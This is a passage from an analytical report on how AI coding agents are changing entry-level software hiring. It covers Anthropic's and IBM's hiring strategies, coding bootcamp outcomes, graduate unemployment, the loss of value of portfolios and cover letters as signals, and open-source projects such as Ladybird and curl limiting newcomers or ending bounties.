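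Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before," as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Experienced researchers once needed large teams to run their experiments, and now Claude does much of that work. By this argument, AI makes the best-informed person on a team more valuable and reduces the need for the others.

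Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been both hopeful and pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in general. In the spring, according to Fortune (2026), he suggested that when people do only the last 10% of a job, that 10% expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology." The hopeful outcome depends on workers being able to do the remaining 10%, which in software is the part beginners have practiced least.

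### Critics and other explanations

Bot Mutiny's summary of the *Guardian* article gives three outside reactions. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale University, said the report was written from the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares" and that no outside auditor had checked it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to give software work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Morgan Frank mentioned cuts after pandemic over-hiring and "AI-washing," in which bosses credit AI for layoffs they might have made anyway. His study of unemployment claims found that the market for AI-exposed jobs worsened before ChatGPT.

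Posada's objection matters because Anthropic sells the agents whose effects it was measuring, and it was about to offer its stock to the public. The percentages of juniors are based on simple counts from personnel records, so they could be distorted mainly by the choice of who counts as junior. The claims that AI caused the fall and that other companies will follow are the most useful to a seller and have the least evidence. Anthropic released no raw data that would let outsiders test them.

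Anthropic economist Peter McCrory, one of the report's four authors, wrote in July 2026 that the company's research did not show a significant effect of AI on the American labor market. Anthropic's measures for existing staff include shares in the company, early warnings about threatened jobs and moves to new roles, but the October report acknowledges that they do not address the slowdown in junior hiring.

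Frank was talking about the wider market, and his explanations fit Anthropic badly. A company founded in 2021 that tripled in the past year has no pandemic excess to work off. It could still have credited AI with a preference for experienced people that it would have had anyway. Two features of the company make this plausible:

- Anthropic can probably recruit almost any experienced engineer it wants, because its shares promised to be valuable, and it may be choosy for that reason alone.
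- Investor Paul Kedrosky estimates the median employee's time at the company at about nine months, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. A company where half the staff are newer than that has few people who know it well enough to train beginners.

The proportion of juniors held steady outside the technical departments, which counts against both explanations, because rapid growth and valuable shares should have affected hiring in sales and finance too. With the non-technical departments as the comparison group, as in a difference-in-differences study, the extra fall in the technical departments is about 18 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because non-technical employees also use agents heavily. The timing still favors AI as a cause more than it does in the national data, because Anthropic's managers made their decisions after agents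 could do the work.

### IBM's promise to triple entry-level hiring

In February 2026, Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's chief human resources officer, told a conference in New York that the company would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year. The increase would be "across the board" and would include "all these jobs that we are being told AI can do," according to Constantz's *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era*. Telecomlive's *IBM to triple hiring for entry-level roles in US, says HR head* calls this a sharp reversal, because IBM's chief executive had said in 2023 that AI would replace some of the same roles.

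IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the US, but it also changed the jobs. It rewrote them around human judgment, dealing with customers and overseeing automated systems, according to Salivio (2026), in *IBM to triple US entry-level hiring amid AI shift*. For a junior engineer, that would mean less routine programming and more time finding out what customers need and checking what the AI produced. IBM says on its website that "learning agility," the ability to pick up new skills quickly, now matters as much as technical skill in new hires. An applicant straight from university can show that they learn quickly, but will struggle to show the good judgment about software in use that Anthropic looks for.

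LaMoreaux gave three main reasons. First, she thinks a future supply of experienced staff will be worth more than the money saved by not hiring now. Fortune (2026) quotes her prediction that the most successful companies in three to five years will be those that "doubled down on entry-level hiring in this environment." Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that IBM also cited the value of human contact and how easily younger workers use AI.

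The argument about younger workers is the weakest, at least for engineers. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, people who understood the problem did far better than novices, and being comfortable with a tool doesn't replace that understanding. The argument about future staff is stronger, but it gives IBM a reason to train people only if enough of them stay. Economists have studied this problem at length in models of training.

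### What IBM has shown so far

IBM declined to say how many people it was hiring. Without a starting figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept its promise or how many jobs the promise would add. Tripling 300 hires would add 600 jobs, and tripling 3,000 would add 6,000.

The starting figure matters even more if it was unusually low. Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm SignalFire that entry-level hiring at 12 large technology companies was about 65% lower than in 2019. If IBM's hiring had fallen as far, tripling it would bring it to 105% of its 2019 level, which would be a recovery more than an expansion. "Across the board" also doesn't specify how many of the new hires would be software engineers, so IBM could keep its promise by recruiting mostly in sales and support.

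IBM was also reducing staff elsewhere. In November 2025, three months before the announcement, it said it would cut a low single-digit percentage of its worldwide workforce. IBM has more than 250,000 employees, so even a 1% cut is over 2,500 people and could easily outnumber the additional juniors. A year later it ended visa sponsorship for most roles in IBM Consulting, its largest division, after the Trump administration tightened the H-1B program for skilled foreign workers. Free Press Journal's *IBM To End Immigration Sponsorship For Most Roles* reports that the affected employees could work abroad or leave by the end of the year.

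A company can employ more juniors and fewer people in total if it replaces some expensive staff with cheaper ones, and it can hire new graduates in the United States while sending experienced people's work overseas. Nothing IBM has published shows that this was the purpose, but readers can't reliably infer its treatment of beginners from the size of its workforce, or the size of its workforce from its entry-level promise.

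IBM's business also did worse than the company had expected. Its revenue rose just 1% in the second quarter of 2026, to $17.2 billion, and its shares fell 25% in a day, according to The Straits Times' *IBM shares plunge 25% as customers shift spending to AI* (2026). *IBM cuts full-year sales outlook after mainframe demand drops 42 percent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that IBM then cut its growth forecast for the year from more than 5% to between 4 and 5%, after mainframe sales fell 42%. Companies that need to save money quickly usually cut hiring first. A count of the juniors IBM hired in the second half of the year would therefore be a much better test of LaMoreaux's argument than the February announcement, which was easy to make.

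IBM, too, has an interest in how the public sees its hiring. It sells AI software and advises other companies on how to use it, and clients may find the advice easier to accept from a company that is hiring young people. *Workforce economics reshapes AI strategy* (Knight, 2026) covers a September interview in which LaMoreaux and the finance chief, Jim Kavanaugh, presented IBM's AI productivity and its staffing decisions as connected sources of value.

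### Why the two companies chose differently

| | Anthropic | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Staff tripled in a year | Revenue up 1% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Main business | AI models and agents | Consulting, software and mainframes |
| Decision | Made junior technical hires a lower priority | Promised to triple entry-level US hires in all departments |
| Reason | Agents do well-specified work, so experience is worth more | Rewritten junior jobs are useful now and supply experienced staff later |
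| Evidence | Shares of hires and staff, without counts | A promise, without a starting figure |

Anthropic and IBM both accept that AI can do much of the work they used to give to beginners, and both want people to supply judgment and supervise the AI. They disagree about whether a beginner can do that job soon enough to be worth hiring. Anthropic looks for people who already have the judgment, while IBM expects to be able to teach it to beginners.

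Each company's choice makes more sense given its business. Anthropic is growing so fast that a new engineer's contribution over the next six months matters a great deal, so a beginner who needs a year to become useful is expensive even at a low salary. Much of its technical work is research and engineering for its own products, where a small group of experts can direct many agents. IBM's consultants work for other organizations, and much of their work is meeting clients, learning how the clients' systems developed and explaining changes to them. A junior can do some of that from the start and learn things about the client that no outside hire would know. Consulting firms also commonly charge clients for employees' time, so a junior may bring in revenue while still learning.

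IBM, by contrast, is growing slowly and has little need for more people of any kind. If it kept its promise, that would be more interesting, because growth alone would not explain it.

### What one company's choice can show

Anthropic's case shows that a company can grow very quickly while hiring few junior engineers, but not that other companies would do as well that way. Anthropic's employees build the models, so they learn what an agent can do earlier than anyone else and can fix some of its failures themselves. A bank with old software, strict regulators and ordinary salaries lacks these advantages. It may also take much longer to adopt agents throughout its work, so Anthropic may be a "leading indicator" of the direction other companies will take but a very poor guide to when they will take it.

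Evidence from other users of Claude suggests that part of the pattern is more general. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), staff at 58 of its customer companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which matches the payroll records. But these companies had already decided that AI was worth paying for, so the interviews can't show how common reduced hiring is among employers in general.

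Anthropic's approach also depends on other employers. If it hires few juniors, it has to fill its senior jobs with people who trained at companies such as IBM. One company can do that indefinitely, especially if it pays well, and it saves the cost of training. But as Hochstein points out, the industry as a whole can't hire its senior engineers from elsewhere. Anthropic's policy works because most other companies train beginners, and it would stop working if most of them copied it.

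## Coding bootcamps and long self-study

Employers can change their plans for hiring juniors within a few months, but applicants have to pay for training before they know what those plans will be. In the 2010s, bootcamps were the quickest training for people without a computing degree. The price made sense if the course led quickly to a well-paid job. Since 2022, graduates have taken longer to find such jobs, and a number of bootcamps have closed.

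### What a bootcamp cost

A typical bootcamp lasted three or four months. The bootcamps that the education company 2U ran with universities took 12 weeks full-time or 24 weeks part-time, according to Campus Technology's *2U Introduces edX Boot Camps* (2022). They included up to 240 hours of live online teaching, along with projects and help with résumés and interviews. Course Report's *2020 Coding Bootcamp Market Size Study* (2020) put the average length at 17.3 weeks and the average price at $14,142.

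The bootcamp industry grew fastest just before the job market weakened. Career Karma, a company that tracks bootcamps, estimated that American schools had 58,756 graduates in 2022. Two-fifths of all bootcamp graduates up to then had finished in 2021 or 2022.

Students who couldn't pay in advance could sometimes sign an income-share agreement (ISA), under which the school charged nothing at the start and took a share of their later income. BloomTech, formerly Lambda School, took 17% from graduates whose qualifying job paid at least $50,000. A graduate earning $60,000 would pay $10,200 a year, and one who found no such job would pay nothing. An ISA therefore partly insures students against a failed job search, but it doesn't replace the pay they give up while studying.

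BloomTech aimed its agreements at people unlikely to have $20,000 for tuition, and nearly all its students used them. In April 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, ordered the school to stop lending to consumers. The CFPB (2024) found that BloomTech had told students the agreements were not loans, although they carried an average finance charge of about $4,000. The school had also advertised placement rates as high as 86%, while its internal figures were closer to 50% and sometimes as low as 30%. Its chief executive publicized a 100% placement rate for a class of one student, according to Law360's *CFPB's Expanding Scope Evident In Coding Bootcamp Fine* (2024).

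### How schools count placements

Placement rates can mislead even when the data are accurate, because they depend on which graduates a school counts. Practicum advertised in its *Outcomes Report 2022* that 87% of graduates found a technology job within six months. The figures came from a survey of 1,613 alumni who reported working in a field relevant to their training, so they left out graduates who never found such work. If 100 people finish a course, 60 eventually find jobs in the field, and 52 of those do so within six months, this method gives a rate of 87%, although only 52% of all graduates found such a job in that time.

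The Council on Integrity in Results Reporting (CIRR), founded in 2016, tried to fix this. Its member schools report on every graduate, including those they can no longer contact, at fixed intervals after the course, and an outside accounting firm checks the results. Membership is voluntary, so the schools with the worst results can stay out. Members also help run the council, and Codesmith, which has the most useful published record, joined its board in 2022.

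### One school from 2021 to 2023

Codesmith is a good test of the market for strong candidates and a poor guide to bootcamps in general. It assesses applicants' JavaScript and their ability to explain technical problems before it admits them. Its graduates of early 2021 had a median starting salary of about $124,000, compared with $80,000 at another school, according to Turing School's *2021 Q3 Jobs and Hiring Report*. Even so, Codesmith's results got much worse:

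| Graduated | Course | Software job within six months | Software job within a year | Median salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | New York, Los Angeles and part-time remote | About 85% | — | $124,000–$125,000 |
| 2022 | Full-time remote | 70.1% | 81.0% | $120,000 |
| 2023 | Full-time remote | — | 70.1% | $110,000 |

The 2023 class needed a year to reach the placement rate that the 2022 class had reached in six months. The share without a software job after a year rose from 19% to 30%. The fall in the placement rate from 2021 to 2022 is less certain because the courses were different.

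Codesmith's *Against the Odds* (2025) presents the 2023 results as proof that the training is still worth the money. It doesn't compare them with the previous year's, so a reader who remembers 70.1% from the earlier report could think nothing had changed. The newer 70.1% also relies more on indirect evidence. Only 55.8% of full-time graduates reported their job and salary to the school, which looked for the rest on LinkedIn. At least 14 points of the 70.1% therefore come from LinkedIn profiles, and the median salary leaves those graduates out.

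The part-time course had a lower placement rate, 60%, but 23.5% of its graduates weren't looking for a new job. Without them, the rate is about 78%. Many part-time students already worked in related technical jobs, so the graduates who did best may have been those who least needed a first job.

### Why schools closed

Coding bootcamps were closing long before AI could do a beginner's work. Fortune (2017) reported that at least eight had closed or announced closures that year, including Dev Bootcamp and The Iron Yard, in a market with too many schools. A closure is therefore weak evidence of AI's effect on bootcamps unless something else connects the two.

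Some recent bootcamp closures have been linked to weak hiring and AI. Momentum Learning, a North Carolina school that had placed 400 graduates in six years, shut in 2024. Its co-founder blamed weak demand for workers and AI's effect on entry-level coding jobs, according to Axios' *Triangle coding bootcamp closes, citing AI* (2024). Launch Academy in Boston suspended its courses in May 2024 after its placement rate fell from 90% to below 60%, according to Slashdot's *Tech Job Slump Hits Coding Bootcamp Graduates as AI Reshapes Industry*.

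The largest exit came in December 2024, when 2U ended a bootcamp business that had worked with more than 50 universities and had over 96,000 graduates. Norden (2024), in *A New Chapter in Tech Training at 2U*, wrote that it did so because employers wanted fewer beginners and could choose from more experienced people, while learners could use shorter, cheaper courses and generative AI. 2U replaced the bootcamps with short certificates in subjects such as Python and machine learning. Short certificates don't provide the experience employers want, so the new customers may be people who already have jobs, and 2U seems to have given up on preparing beginners for a first one.

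A company announcing a closure has an incentive to blame the market. The analyst blog On EdTech's *Sometimes It's Better to Walk Away* pointed to poor results for students, the risk to universities that licensed their names, and lawsuits. 2U had also gone through bankruptcy that year. Other providers were still signing new agreements with universities.

Codesmith's results fell even though it counted every graduate and had the count audited, so misleading claims can't explain the fall. Coding agents can't explain it either, because they arrived in early 2025, after the 2023 class had finished its first year of searching. The fall coincides with the drop in junior vacancies, which began in 2022. AI may have contributed to that drop, but the slump that followed the hiring boom probably mattered more at first.

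Competition from graduates made the shortage worse for bootcamp students. The number of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024, according to Hollingsworth and Forster. Many bootcamp students also had degrees but were usually changing careers, according to *Have Coding Boot Camps Lost Their Appeal?* (Palmer, 2025). An employer with plenty of computing graduates to choose from has little reason to consider a history graduate who has studied JavaScript for 12 weeks.

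AI also competes with bootcamps' teaching, but it probably hurt them more through its effect on jobs. Someone who can ask a chatbot to explain an error has less reason to pay $14,000 for lessons, even if they learn less that way. Free lessons were available long before chatbots, though, and people paid for bootcamps mainly to get a job.

Inflated claims make bootcamps' earlier success look greater than it was. BloomTech's advertisements date from 2017 to 2019, when employers were hiring heavily, but even then the school placed only about half its graduates.

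The claims about job prospects also continued after the boom. IronCircle, which taught cybersecurity through more than 20 universities, often charged as much as $18,900 and closed abruptly in June 2026. *A university-branded boot camp promised tech jobs. It delivered only debt* (Butrymowicz, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 35 former students and employees, who described improbable or false statements about job prospects. Some of the universities earned millions of dollars from the programs. IronCircle trained people for security monitoring jobs, so its failure is weak evidence about programmers, but like coding bootcamps it enrolled people without technical degrees.

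### Learning without a school

It's hard to say how many developers are self-taught. About half of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2024 survey had not learned to code at school, but many of them had degrees. At most a third of all respondents had neither a bachelor's nor a master's degree, and that group includes bootcamp graduates and people still at university. Employers hired many of these developers years ago, so the figures are a poor guide to a beginner's chances of being hired now.

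How long self-study takes is even less certain, because self-taught programmers don't enroll anywhere and nobody records when they start or give up. Course lengths give a rough idea. Fortune's ranking of software engineering bootcamps includes a free self-guided course with more than 500 hours of content. Someone studying ten hours a week around a job would need about a year to finish it, before building a portfolio or applying for jobs.

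The evidence that job searches have lengthened is stronger than the evidence that preparation has. The Codesmith figures are the strongest evidence of longer searches, and individual cases fit them. One Codesmith graduate, who had already attended another bootcamp, sent more than 1,000 applications over a year before getting a one-year contract at Meta. The Star's *From bootcamp to bust* (2025) describes Jonathan Kim, who had applied for more than 600 software jobs over 50 weeks. Newspapers choose striking cases, so these do not show how long a typical search takes.

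Some bootcamps now offer more preparation. App Academy's course runs for 24 to 48 weeks and costs $20,000 to $36,000, well above the 2020 averages. Rutgers (2024) added free structured study and career guidance after its bootcamps ended. The extra teaching is useful to graduates who are still looking for work, but it also means the course alone was no longer enough.

### Computer science graduates

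A computing degree has become less reliable protection against unemployment, though it is still worth more than most degrees. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes figures by subject for people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. It also counts graduates as underemployed if their job doesn't usually require a degree. Techstrong.it (2026) reports the latest figures, which cover 2024:

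| Subject | Median early pay | Underemployed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | $58,000 | 39.4% | 4.2% |
| Computer science | $87,000 | 19.1% | 7.0% |
| Computer engineering | $90,000 | 15.8% | 7.8% |
| Philosophy | $52,000 | 47.1% | 5.1% |

The other columns matter more than the unemployment rate, although news stories have focused on philosophy graduates' lower unemployment. If the underemployment rate applies to people with jobs, about 75 of every 100 computer science graduates in the labor force have a job that needs a degree, compared with 58 for all subjects and 50 for philosophy. Some computer science graduates may also be unemployed because they are holding out for a job in their field, when a philosophy graduate would have taken something else.

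The job market for computer science graduates has still worsened. Their unemployment rate was 6.1% in the 2023 figures. Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* found that their job market was very strong by historical standards as late as 2023, but that employment of young graduates in computer occupations barely grew during much of 2023 and 2024.

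Newer figures cover graduates of all subjects together. Unemployment among recent graduates fell to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, while underemployment edged up to 42.5% (*College graduate unemployment eases*, 2026). In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied June to August 2026, when the new class was entering the job market. They found no jump in graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without a degree. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

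That is evidence against a sudden AI shock to graduates as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about programmers, who are a small part of the sample, and it leaves out anyone who has gone back to university. If computing graduates were enrolling in master's programs to wait out the slump, the unemployment figures would be lower as a result.

It is unclear whether they are doing so. The University of Maryland's *UMD Computer Science Graduates Report 95% Job Placement Rate* mentions that some 2025 graduates went on to graduate study, but one department's survey can't show a trend. The 95% placement rate also depends on who answered the survey. Younger students are responding by avoiding the subject, and enrollment in computer and information science at four-year institutions had fallen 8.4% by spring 2026.

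The evidence is clearer that students are adding AI skills, mostly because employers ask for them. Hollingsworth and Forster report that Jack Zemke, a Tulane University student, sent hundreds of applications and got little response. A group project on an AI search tool then got him a job at a civil engineering firm that wanted someone to promote AI to its staff, and a year later an AI startup hired him. Universities told the reporters that more of the hiring now comes from smaller businesses. Georgia Tech has started giving students a month of training in the skills AT&T wants before they begin internships at the company. Nicholas Mattei, who teaches computer science at Tulane, said that companies want graduates who can skip the junior job and start in something like middle management.

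Some students still find jobs by the traditional route. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a 20-year-old who sent hundreds of internship applications, then received four full-time offers and accepted one from a large Silicon Valley company. He credited his success to leading a student coding club, which had made him visible to recruiters. Career changers who study alone at home have no equivalent of such a club.

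### Who can afford to wait

An invented example shows how quickly a falling placement rate and a longer search change the value of training. A course costs $14,000 in fees, and six months away from a $36,000 job costs $18,000 in lost pay. A software job would add $25,000 a year to the student's earnings. If $p$ is the chance of getting one, the expected payback time is

$$\frac{14{,}000 + 18{,}000}{25{,}000\,p}.$$

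| | Total cost | Chance of a job | Expected payback | Payback for those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good market | $32,000 | 80% | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Poor market | $32,000 | 40% | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |
| Poor market and another unpaid year | $68,000 | 40% | 6.8 years | 2.7 years |

The last column shows why success stories are misleading. People who get a job recover their money fairly soon even in the worst case, but 60 in 100 students never recover it, and the extra year more than doubles their loss. The extra year might improve a student's chance of getting a job, but that chance would have to rise from 40% to 85% to bring the payback time back to 3.2 years.

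An ISA helps with only part of this. If it replaces the $14,000 fee with $18,000 from those who get a job, the extra $4,000 is in line with BloomTech's average finance charge. The ISA then costs less on average than paying in advance whenever the chance of a job is below 78%. In the poor market, the expected fee falls to $7,200. But the student still has to live without pay, which accounts for $54,000 of the $68,000 in the last row.

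Of Codesmith's 2022 graduates who had no software job after six months, a little over a third had one after a year. When a first job takes that long to find, who gets hired depends partly on how long applicants can go without pay. Someone with savings or a working partner can keep looking for a year, while an equally good programmer with rent due may have to stop.

There is little direct evidence on this, because Codesmith's outcome reports record salaries and job titles but not students' savings or family income. Individual accounts show the financial pressure. Zemke was considering moving back in with his parents before he found work. Christopher Collins, an IronCircle student, had agreed to pay about $5,500 and couldn't return to truck driving because of an injury. He kept getting overdue-payment notices after the school closed. International students may be unable to wait at all, since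 they generally need an employer to sponsor a visa, and many of the smaller companies now hiring have little experience with sponsorship.

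## Portfolios, open-source work and interviews when AI can write the code

People who spend a year applying for jobs can use the time to build projects. A portfolio matters most to applicants without a computing degree or a previous software job, who have little else to show an employer. It used to be good evidence of skill because a decent program took a long time to write, especially for weaker programmers. Coding agents have made the work faster for everyone, and may have saved the weakest programmers the most time.

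### Why a project used to count

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of signaling in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), with education as his example. Employers can't see an applicant's ability, but they can see what the applicant has done. If an activity takes weaker applicants more effort, there may be an amount of it that only stronger applicants find worthwhile. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even if the activity teaches applicants nothing.

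Suppose a job is worth 200 hours of effort to an applicant, and a certain project takes a strong programmer 100 hours and a weak one 300. Only the strong programmer has reason to build it, so an employer who sees it knows that a strong programmer made it. If a coding agent cuts the work to 10 hours for the strong programmer and 20 for the weak one, both build the project, and the employer can't use it to tell them apart.

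Employers could ask for more. With the agent, a project eleven times as large takes 110 hours and 220 hours, and only the strong programmer would build it. If $V$ is the value of the job in hours, and $c_s$ and $c_w$ are the hours that the strong and weak programmers need for the same project, the strong programmer has to spend just over

$$V \times \frac{c_s}{c_w}$$

hours to stand out. The speed of the tools drops out, and only the ratio between the two programmers matters.

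| | Strong programmer's hours per project | Weak programmer's hours per project | Hours the strong programmer needs to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 300 | 67 |
| AI narrows the gap | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| AI widens the gap | 10 | 60 | 33 |

In the second row, AI makes the strong programmer ten times faster, but proving their skill takes 50% longer than before. The third row is also possible. Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast interview with the economist Bo Cowgill, describes his finding that generative AI can either shrink the differences between applicants or make skill easier to see, depending on who gains most from it. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, people with at least an intermediate grasp of the task succeeded about twice as often as novices. If every attempt took equally long, novices would need about twice as many hours per success,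 as in the second row. But the study has no measurements of the same people without AI, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) reaches the same result in a theoretical model, in which able people need to do more work to prove themselves when imitation is easier. The model also includes evidence that AI can't easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. Able applicants use the trial first, and add portfolio work only if the trial is too short to deter weaker applicants by itself. Vaccari has no data on the size of these effects.

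Employers also have to review the projects they ask for. A manager with 300 applicants can't review 300 projects ten times as large as before, so most managers will judge projects of the old size, which no longer distinguish one applicant from another.

### Cover letters for coding jobs

The best measurements of a signal losing its value come from cover letters. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small jobs and freelancers around the world apply with a price and a short letter. The sample has 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

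The site records when a worker first opens a job post and when they apply, so the researchers could estimate how long each letter took. They had a language model score the letters from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they were tailored to the job. Letters that workers copied almost word for word from their own earlier ones got no credit for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT, a letter tailored one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Workers who spent longer on their letters wrote better ones and also did better work, so employers had good reason to care about the letters. Among those hired, workers whose letters were one standard deviation better were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average letter took only a minute and a half, so a signal can work even if it takes little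 time to produce.

In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a tool that writes the letter with one click. Its letters averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT. From late March 2024, a letter one standard deviation better was worth the same as a $14.85 price cut, down 42%. Scores no longer predicted who would do the job well. Among letters from the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

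The time a worker spent on the application still predicted good work almost as well as before. Employers can't see that time, so they could no longer pick out the conscientious workers, who were still on the site. Only 14% of applications after ChatGPT's release used the site's own tool, though other workers may have used a chatbot elsewhere. Since employers couldn't tell which letters came from AI, people who wrote their own also lost some of the credit for them.

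To find out who would gain and lose if letters became worthless as evidence, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. They inferred each worker's ability and costs from the prices and effort that the worker chose. They then simulated the same market with no informative letters at all:

- Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.
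- The able workers who charged most lost the most, at 24%, because competition shifted to price.
- Average pay fell 5%.
- Employers came out slightly ahead, because lower pay made up for weaker workers.

In the simulation, letters lose all their value as a signal, whereas real letters in 2024 kept more than half of it. The simulation also assumes the signalling explanation, since it measures ability partly by the effort people put into letters. Still, if employers lose nothing when they can't identify the best workers, as the simulation suggests, they have little reason to pay for a better test.

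Other studies of application letters agree that AI helps weaker writers most, but disagree about whether it gets them more replies or interviews. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that access to the AI tool on Freelancer.com improved workers' letters and raised their chance of hearing back from an employer. *Labor market signals* (2026), in the *Journal of Labor Economics*, found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters without getting them more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that recruiters care little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more.

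### What carries over to code

Like a cover letter, a finished program doesn't show an employer how long it took or who made the decisions. This hurts newcomers most. On Freelancer.com, the other things employers could see, such as a worker's ratings and country, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. Freelancers with a long record could at least point to it, but beginners have nothing else to show when their letters no longer count.

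Code is mostly better evidence about an applicant than a cover letter. An employer can run a program, read it and ask the applicant why it works the way it does, whereas a cover letter has no use after the hire. Writing a letter with AI hides something from the employer, but directing a coding agent is now much of the job. A project built with an agent may therefore be better evidence than one typed by hand, provided that the applicant made the decisions.

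Some employers still look at candidates' own projects. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Can Make Up to $560,000* reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, looks for "side quests", meaning hobbies and weekend projects that candidates started themselves. Cherny also wants engineers who can contribute to product decisions. Jack Zemke, the Tulane student whose AI search tool got him a job, had a project with an obvious use. These examples suggest that the value of a portfolio has moved from the code to the choice of what to build. But there are only a few of them, and Galdin and Silbert's figures give reason to expect portfolios to lose value but don't measure how much.

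A hiring mistake also costs more in ordinary employment than on Freelancer.com, where the average winning bid was about $110. A company that will pay a junior $100,000 a year has much more reason to check applicants.

### Open-source projects and newcomers

Open-source software has code that anyone may read and reuse, and most projects have let strangers propose changes. Unlike a private project, this gave beginners a review from an experienced engineer and, if the change was accepted, public proof that their work met a real team's standards.

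Contributions also showed maintainers, the people who run a project, whom they could trust. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) explains that a large patch, or proposed change, used to imply a lot of effort, and that this effort was a reasonable sign of good faith, but that AI has ended this. On June 5, 2026, Ladybird, a project to build a new web browser, stopped taking pull requests from the public and closed all open ones. It is about to ship its browser to real users, and one disguised flaw could be enough for an attacker. Kling acknowledges that many of Ladybird's maintainers got their start by sending patches to projects they cared about.

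The drawing software project tldraw had already begun closing outside pull requests automatically. Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, says the cause was a flood of poor AI-written ones, but that banning AI would miss the point, because tldraw's own developers use it. RedMonk, an analyst firm, quotes Ruiz asking why a project would want outsiders to write its code at all if writing is the easy part. This reasoning is a bigger problem for newcomers than the flood of poor submissions. Maintainers can filter those out, but if their own agents can do a simple fix in minutes, they no longer need a good submission from a beginner either. Latent Space reports that maintainers of several projects now direct agents instead of reviewing strangers' code.

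Other projects still accept newcomers but limit what they can contribute. The game engine project Godot (2026) is barring anyone with three or fewer accepted pull requests from proposing new features without permission, so that they start with bug fixes and documentation. It is also banning substantial AI-written code. Godot's reviewers are volunteers, and part of their reward is teaching someone who may later become a maintainer. They lose that if contributors simply paste their comments into a chatbot. The project behind the Python tool mypy is neutral about AI in general but discourages newcomers from using it, according to *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*, a discussion among scientific programmers.

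These rules are meant to preserve the learning, but beginners who follow them have to work without the tools that employers expect them to know. The rules are also hard to enforce, because a maintainer can't reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a bug fix.

Another solution is to rely on personal recommendation. Willison (2026) describes Vouch, a system by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto in which nobody can contribute to a project until an existing contributor vouches for them. This is easy for a beginner who already knows a contributor, but other beginners have to get to know one first, and people used to do that by contributing code.

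The old system of contributing to open source also kept people out. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes how early contributors had to join a mailing list, learn its customs and format their patches correctly, which selected for commitment but put many people off. Some beginners also abused the later, easier system. *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, from the note-taking app Joplin, criticises contributions that people may have made just to improve their CVs. At Joplin, reviewing a feature now takes longer than producing one.

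#### curl and its bug bounty

From April 2019, curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find security flaws. The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, an average of more than $1,100 each. It let people with no credentials earn money and build a public record of their skill.

More than 15% of the reports sent to the bug bounty program of curl, an open-source project, used to describe real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5% as people submitted convincing but false reports generated by chatbots. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, ended the rewards on January 31, 2026, as he explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

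Within weeks the nonsense reports had stopped. By April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15 to 16% of reports were again real vulnerabilities, although almost all reports now involved AI, and that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Because the share confirmed had also at least tripled, curl had about six times as many real flaws to fix. Stenberg was soon working longer hours than ever, which worried his wife. curl stopped paying for reports at about the same time as AI models improved, so its experience can't show which change improved the reports.

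A beginner with an AI model and some patience can now find a real flaw in curl, one of the world's most widely used programs, which would have been a remarkable achievement in 2021. But curl also gets detailed duplicate reports from people using similar tools, and it no longer pays for any reports. Employers should be less impressed than before by "found a vulnerability in curl" on a résumé.

Ladybird, tldraw and curl drew attention because their decisions were unusual, and most of the evidence comes from their own announcements. That evidence doesn't show how many projects have closed to outsiders or how many juniors have got a job through open source.

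### How employers now interview

The traditional coding interview asks a candidate to solve a small programming problem while an engineer watches. It gave people without degrees a chance to prove themselves, but AI can now solve most such problems in seconds. *Tech hiring*, from the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, describes a company that fired an engineer after two weeks when it discovered they had used AI to cheat in a remote interview.

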